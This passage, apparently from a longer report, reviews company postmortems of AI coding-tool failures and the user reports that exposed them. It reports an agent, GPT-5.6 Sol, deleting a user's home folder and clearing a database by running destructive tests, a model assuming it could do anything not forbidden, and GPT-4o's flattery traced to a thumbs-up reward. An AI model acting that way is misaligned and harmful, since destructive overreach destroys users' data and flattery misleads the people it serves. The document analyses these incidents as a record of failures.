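Anthropic said it could find and fix the Claude Code faults because users had sent feedback or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. It credited these reports rather than public pressure in general, although pressure may have persuaded Anthropic to look harder.

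### Files deleted by GPT-5.6

Users can sometimes recognise a failure without a theory of how the model works. On 10 July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model had deleted "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. His screenshot showed the command that deleted them. Another screenshot showed output from the model stating that it had cleared a database by mistakenly running destructive tests.

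The files were gone, so nobody had to estimate a success rate or compare the model with an earlier version. The session record also showed the agent's command, which made it hard to blame chance or a badly worded prompt.

OpenAI explained the cause within a week. On most Mac and Linux computers, a variable called $HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model sometimes tried to point this variable at a temporary folder, then deleted the real personal folder by mistake when cleaning up. Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026) on 16 July, said this most often happened when users had given Codex full access to their computer and turned off its protections. OpenAI knew of only "a handful" of cases. The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* that OpenAI planned to add safeguards and steer people towards safer settings.

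The AI Incident Database soon listed the incident as number 1671, and the OECD's incident monitor followed within two days with an entry titled *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

A clear failure can go unresolved for months. In March, a Codex user in Australia had reported a similar loss with the older GPT-5.4 in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026). Files had vanished from the desktop and several projects while Codex had full access. The cause may have been different because the user was on Windows. OpenAI had also warned in its safety report on GPT-5.6 that the model could be too persistent and could assume it was allowed to do anything nobody had forbidden. Shumer's post was therefore a vivid example of a risk that was already at least partly known. He had a large audience, and OpenAI's president contacted him to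 offer help.

### What the companies' accounts leave out

The companies wrote these postmortems about their own products, and outsiders can check only parts of them. The environment-variable fault shows that a long and apparently candid account can still miss something. InfoQ (2026) reports that Reddit users found another gap in Anthropic's April account, which did not discuss how Claude Code hands some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model. Nobody has shown that these handoffs caused the complaints, but users cannot rule it out from outside.

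Companies also have a reason to describe a decline as an accident. Anthropic wrote in April that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it had deliberately lowered the effort setting, knowing that this slightly reduced Claude's performance in tests. Its statement can still be true, because the setting is part of the product and the model itself did not change. But users who suspected that Anthropic had traded some quality for speed and lower usage were right about the effort setting. Anthropic denied that it lowered the setting because of a shortage of computing power, and no published evidence settles whether it did.

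How a company responds before it finishes investigating can also affect whether users believe the result. In mid-April, Anthropic declined to answer specific questions on the record from Fortune (2026). Some users later told the magazine they felt "gaslit" by the company's first response, a complaint close to Cotter's idea of "black box gaslighting". Anthropic told Fortune that it had documented the causes in full. A technology executive quoted by LeadDev welcomed the postmortem but noted it came about seven weeks after the first change. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", although the models were not to blame.

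Finding a fault does not prove that it caused the complaints. Large software products always contain bugs, so a week of intensive searching will usually find some. The evidence would be more convincing if, after the fix, complaints fell sharply among the affected users but not among others. None of the four accounts gives figures for this comparison.

These cases also cannot show how often complaints are right, because companies seldom publish a postmortem after finding nothing. Suppose a company investigates 20 waves of complaints, finds a fault behind four, and writes about only those. Users would appear to be right every time, although the company found a fault only one time in five. Even one in five could be too low, because the company may have missed faults behind some of the other 16 waves. The Codex account is a partial exception, because OpenAI published it despite finding no large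 fault.

The table compares the four investigations, the later discovery about Codex, and the file deletions.

| Case | Symptom | What people suspected | Cause found | Time from start to fix | Signal that led to the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery and excessive agreement | Testers felt that something was "off" | Combined training changes, including a reward for thumbs-up ratings | About 3 days to the first correction | User feedback and internal monitoring after release |
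| Claude, August to September 2025 | Inconsistent answers, stray foreign characters | Deliberate throttling | Three infrastructure bugs | 30 days for the first bug, 8 to 18 for the others | More frequent complaints and detailed user reports |
| Codex, September to October 2025 | Less accurate or slower work | A steady decline | Several small faults, including older hardware and repeated summarising | About 6 weeks from the rise in complaints to the findings | Feedback linked to sessions and hardware, evaluations, and data on users who left |
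| Codex, October 2025 to January 2026 | Some programs ran over ten times slower | One user suspected missing environment variables | A security precaution that removed them | 100 days | A public report with a diagnosis and a way to reproduce the fault |
| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition and careless edits | Reduced thinking, hidden from users to save computing power | Lower effort setting, caching bug and limit on length | 34, 15 and 4 days | Submitted sessions and reproducible examples, then broader evaluations |
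| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Deleted files | No theory needed | Mistaken deletion of the user's personal folder | 6 days to an explanation | Screenshots and reports of lost files |
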